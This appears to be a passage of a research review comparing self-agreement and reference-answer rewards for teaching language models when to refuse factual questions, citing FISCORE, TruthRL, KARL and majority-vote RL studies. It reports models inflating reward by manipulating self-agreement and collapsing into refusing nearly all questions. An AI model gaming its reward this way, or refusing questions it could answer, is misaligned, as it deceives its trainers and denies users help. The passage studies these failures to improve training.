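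CARE trains small classifiers to predict which majority answers are wrong and how much a correction would change the training signal. It also drops all but the most reliable unlabelled questions, which accounts for much of its lead over the other selection methods. Those methods also improved when Wang, Lu and colleagues trained only on the questions with reference answers. For refusal tuning, this suggests leaving out doubtful questions that a developer can't check.

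CARE's rule for choosing questions shouldn't carry over directly to refusal tuning. In the kind of reinforcement learning CARE is used for, the model learns from how each answer's reward compares with the average for the same question. If all eight sampled answers are "Sydney", they all earn a reward under the majority label and none does under the reference answer, "Canberra". The rewards are equal either way, so the model learns nothing from the question, and CARE's measure gives the correction a value of zero. If five are "Sydney" and three are "Canberra", the correction reverses every comparison and has the highest possible value. In refusal tuning, correcting the unanimous "Sydney" changes the label from "answer" to "refuse", so it is one of the most useful corrections available.

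Suppose a model's samples agree on 600 of 1,000 questions, and the agreed answer is wrong on 90 of them. On the other 400 the samples disagree, but the model's answer is right on 80. A developer can get reference answers for 200 questions. Choosing them at random would find about 18 of the 90 repeated mistakes, and choosing only among questions with agreeing samples would find about 30. Using a correctness probe or a second model to pick the 200 most doubtful of those might find, say, 60. Checking 200 of the questions where samples disagree would find none of the repeated mistakes, but it would recover about 40 right answers that the model would otherwise learn to refuse. The best choice depends on whether false answers or unnecessary refusals do more harm. These numbers are illustrative, and none of the experiments here tested such a rule for refusal tuning.

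Part of the budget should still go to randomly chosen questions. A sample selected for likely mistakes overstates how often the model is wrong, so a developer who used it to set the threshold would make the model refuse too often.

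## Does the comparison change when refusal is trained by reinforcement learning?

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer measures the model's self-agreement once, before training, and the labels stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers throughout training and is rewarded for them. If the reward depends on how well those answers agree, the model can increase its reward by changing how much it agrees with itself, without getting better at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones. It can't increase a reward based on reference answers this way, because training doesn't change the reference answers.

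Most of the experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model samples a group of replies, and each reply earns a reward. The reply's "advantage" is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and limits how much the model can change in one step. If six of ten replies get a reward of 1 and four get 0, the six have an advantage of 0.82 and the four have −1.22. If all ten get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

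### Rewarding confidence that matches agreement

An and Xu came closest to training refusal on self-agreement measured during training. In their method, FISCORE, the model gives ten answers to each question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". An "unsure" counts as a refusal. They group the answers by meaning and give 1 point for "sure" in a group of at least five answers, or for "unsure" in a smaller group. An answer that matches the reference earns 4 more points. The points are as follows, excluding a reward for correct formatting.

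| Answer | With "sure" | With "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| Right, in a group of five or more | 5 | 4 |
| Right, in a smaller group | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong, in a group of five or more | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, in a smaller group | 0 | 1 |

The reference answer affects the points for the answer but not whether "sure" or "unsure" counts as correct. If all ten samples are "Sydney", none earns the 4 points, but "sure" still scores higher than "unsure". Training then reinforces a self-consistent error even though the reward includes reference answers. The reference answers can correct the error only if at least one sample is the right answer, "Canberra".

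When An and Xu removed the reference-answer reward, Qwen2.5-7B refused almost every question on TriviaQA. They had feared it would repeat one wrong answer instead. A model can earn the full reward for confidence either by giving ten different wrong answers and marking them all "unsure" or by repeating one wrong answer ten times and marking it "sure" each time.

The choice of training questions may have made the model more likely to refuse. An and Xu removed questions with semantic entropy below 1. If they measured it on ten samples, at most six answers to any remaining question had the same meaning. At the start of training, "unsure" was therefore correct for at least four of the ten answers to every question, and for all ten if no group of matching answers reached five. A model that begins to say "unsure" more often can then get more reward by varying its answers further.

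F1_rel, the combined score for answering and refusing, rose steadily as An and Xu increased the weight of the reference-answer reward from zero. The published method therefore uses reference answers, although its rule for when to refuse uses only self-agreement.

### FISCORE on unfamiliar questions

An and Xu compared FISCORE with SE-Tuning, the supervised method that uses semantic entropy labels, and with GRPO-SE, which combines semantic entropy with GRPO. All three methods used ParaRel as training data. The out-of-domain columns are averages over TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ.

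| Model and method | F1_rel, in-domain | F1_rel, out-of-domain | Right answers, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before tuning | – | – | 56.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, SE-Tuning | 76.6 | 39.6 | 14.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, GRPO-SE | 73.9 | 57.2 | 35.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, FISCORE | 74.3 | 64.8 | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before tuning | – | – | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SE-Tuning | 76.5 | 48.9 | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO-SE | 79.0 | 62.8 | 37.7% |
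| Qwen2.5-7B, FISCORE | 76.6 | 70.8 | 43.2% |

The three methods score about the same in domain. Out of domain, GRPO-SE beats SE-Tuning on all six tests and FISCORE beats GRPO-SE on all six, mostly because the models refuse fewer questions they could have answered. For Llama on TriviaQA, the F1 scores imply that SE-Tuning answered about 24% of questions correctly and 14% incorrectly, while FISCORE answered about 62% correctly and 19% incorrectly. FISCORE is the better choice there unless a wrong answer is penalized nearly eight times as much as a right one is rewarded.

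It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from reinforcement learning, because the models also respond in different formats. The SE-Tuning models output "I don't know" instead of an answer, whereas the other two always answer first and then judge the answer. The judging format alone doesn't explain the gain, because untrained models prompted to use it averaged an out-of-domain F1_rel of only 43, but it may help training. It also makes FISCORE three to four times slower than ordinary answering.

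GRPO-SE can't serve as the missing test of training with a reference-free reward, because its reward may well use reference answers. An and Xu describe the reward as a coarse signal based on semantic uncertainty but give no formula for it. They trained GRPO-SE on the same data as SE-Tuning, where the target for every "answer" question is the reference answer.

An and Xu attribute FISCORE's lead over GRPO-SE to judging each answer separately, but the reference-answer reward is another possible cause. FISCORE raised Llama's share of correct answers on ParaRel from 49% to 59%, while GRPO-SE lowered it to 35%. So FISCORE improved the answers themselves, which agreement alone is unlikely to have done. An and Xu did not run a direct test, which would keep FISCORE's format and reference-answer reward and change only whether agreement or correctness decides between "sure" and "unsure".

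### Rewards based on reference answers

The simplest correctness reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. In tests without retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 53% of all questions to 21% on average, and its refusals rose from 15% to 48%. Its right answers hardly changed, going from 32% to 31%. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61% to 13% and its refusals rose from 16% to 68%, but its right answers also fell, from 23% to 19%.

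Supervised training with reference answers did much worse on the same data. Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning refused about as often as TruthRL on Llama, but 63% of its answers were wrong, compared with 40% for TruthRL and 62% for the untrained model. This version trained the model to give the reference answer whenever at least one of 256 samples was right, so it may have taught the model to answer many questions it usually got wrong.

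With a refusal reward of a, a model maximizes its expected reward by answering when its chance of being right is above (1 + a) / 2. Wei and colleagues tried refusal rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. With retrieved documents, the refusal rate on CRAG rose from 15% to 24% and then 34%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a much narrower range of refusal rates when they varied TruthRL's refusal reward, so a developer can't rely on the refusal reward to control coverage.

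Wei and colleagues also tested whether labels fixed before training could improve the reward. They gave the model a point for refusing any question on which all 256 earlier samples had been wrong. The average score, right answers minus wrong ones, fell from 25.6 to 23.2 points. They attribute the drop to the labels going out of date as the model learned.

Correctness rewards can also teach a model to refuse almost every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language model judge with a rule-based check, the trained model refused 96% of the CRAG questions and answered none correctly. A faulty check does more damage in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning because each right answer it rejects pushes the model toward refusing. The model then answers less often and has fewer chances to earn a reward for being right.

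In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced a similar collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, every refusal in such a group has a positive advantage. These groups are common early in training, so the model can learn to refuse before it learns which questions it can answer. In one setting, with 64 questions per update, the model soon refused every question, and learning stopped because all rewards were equal.

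KARL changes the reward for refusing as the model changes. If at least one of eight samples from the current model is right, a right answer gets a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal gets −1. If none is right, a refusal gets 1 and a wrong answer gets −1. This works like a correctness label that is updated each time the question comes up. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a simpler scheme that rewards only right answers, so that the model doesn't settle too early on refusing. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on Natural Questions.

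| Training | Natural Questions: right | wrong | refused | BioASQ: right | wrong | refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 27.9% | 6.5% | 65.6% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |

Whether KARL is the better trade-off, as Gao and colleagues present it, depends on how heavily the scoring penalizes wrong answers. On Natural Questions, KARL beats TruthRL's reward only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the credit for a right one. On BioASQ, which is out of domain, the limit is 3.4 times.

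In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried to train a model to adjust to different penalties for wrong answers. They gave the model a confidence threshold t, then rewarded it with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a refusal, and deducted t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. The stated threshold had little effect on the model, which refused too often even when there was no penalty for wrong answers.

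Their second reward removed refusals from training. The model states a probability p that its answer is right, and earns 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time earns the most on average by stating 0.7. After training, the developer chooses the probability below which the model refuses.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with this reward only on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA, where it could correctly answer about 6% of the questions. Their scores at a threshold of 0.5 imply that wrong answers fell from at least 80% of the questions to at most 46%, and that refusals rose from at most about 20% to at least 48%. The AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Some of what the model learned about its confidence in mathematics therefore carried over to factual questions.

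None of these three studies compared its correctness reward with a self-agreement reward on the same data. Wei et al. and Gao et al. both include a baseline called RLKF, but it learns from preferences based on answers sampled before training. Yue and Vance come closest, but they fixed the majority answers before training, so the model could not increase its reward by changing how much it agreed with itself.

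Reference answers may help reinforcement learning more by improving the answers than by improving the choice of when to refuse. TruthRL's whole advantage over the semantic entropy filter that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested came from better answers, which added about 5 points on average. The researchers then trained models only to answer correctly and used a classifier to decide when to refuse. Both steps used reference answers. This approach had an average hallucination rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and won 17 of 27 comparisons.

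### When majority-vote rewards work for reasoning

Researchers have studied self-agreement rewards much more for improving answers in mathematics than for teaching refusal. Each sampled answer usually gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer in its group and 0 otherwise.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with this reward and once with reference answers. They explain why wrong majority answers do less harm than expected. Each update combines 256 problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the errors in different labels push the model in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, so with four times as many problems the combined error only doubles, while the useful signal the problems share grows up to fourfold.

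On five models, the expected updates from the two rewards pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. To test the explanation, Wilson and colleagues corrupted some of the rewards. Flipping about 20% of them at random left the direction unchanged. They then flipped the same share by a rule, counting the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. This reduced the cosine between the two directions from about 1 to 0.29. When they flipped about 30% by this rule, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

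The two training runs still ended differently. After 20 steps, the majority-vote reward had raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26 points from reference answers. But it had raised the accuracy of the majority among 64 answers by only 3 points, compared with 10 from reference answers. The majority-vote model had mostly learned to give its existing majority answer more often. At the start, the share of samples that matched the majority was 9 points higher than the share that were correct. This gap stayed at 9 to 10 points with reference answers but grew to 15 with the majority-vote reward, so agreement became a less accurate guide to correctness even as that model's accuracy improved.

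Longer training with a majority-vote reward can make a model give the same answer to a question almost every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems, *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that self-agreement rose much faster when rewards came from voting than when they came from reference answers.

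In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to different questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that, after 846 steps of training on science problems, gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated questions. In one case, it did so even though its written reasoning had reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams. All the samples gave 0, so all earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports that the accuracy of majority answers fell sharply during this kind of training. These findings are compatible with those of Wilson and colleagues, who followed training for only 20 steps and warn that small errors may build up over a longer run.

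Some methods reduce the risk by relying less on the majority answer. *RESTRAIN* (2025) gives some weight to every answer and less weight to questions on which the samples disagree. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) reward the majority answer only if a computer can verify a proof of it written in the language Lean. They report single-answer accuracy comparable to that of training with reference answers. No such proof exists for most factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book.

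### How far this applies to refusal

Errors in a reward for refusing are less likely to cancel out than errors in a reward for mathematics answers. "Unsure" is the same reply to every question, whereas wrong answers to different problems may have little in common. If the reward wrongly favours "unsure" on many questions, those errors all push the model towards refusing. Wilson and colleagues found that rewards favouring one kind of response on every problem, such as confident answers, pointed measurably away from the correct direction. They didn't test refusals, but An and Xu's model that learned to say "unsure" to nearly everything fits this pattern.

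The comparison of directions also leaves out problems on which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, which made up 92 of the 256 problems in one batch. The problems with only wrong answers matter most for refusal, because they include the questions a model should learn to refuse. The results for mathematics therefore give little reason to expect a majority-vote reward to work as well for refusal.

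Fixing the labels before training, as Yue and Vance did, removes the incentive to manipulate agreement but can limit how much the answers improve. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the untrained model were nearly as accurate as those from the current model, but produced much less of the improvement that reference answers would have produced. Periodically updating the labels with a saved copy of the model would make them harder to manipulate than a reward recomputed at every step, but none of these studies tested this for refusal.
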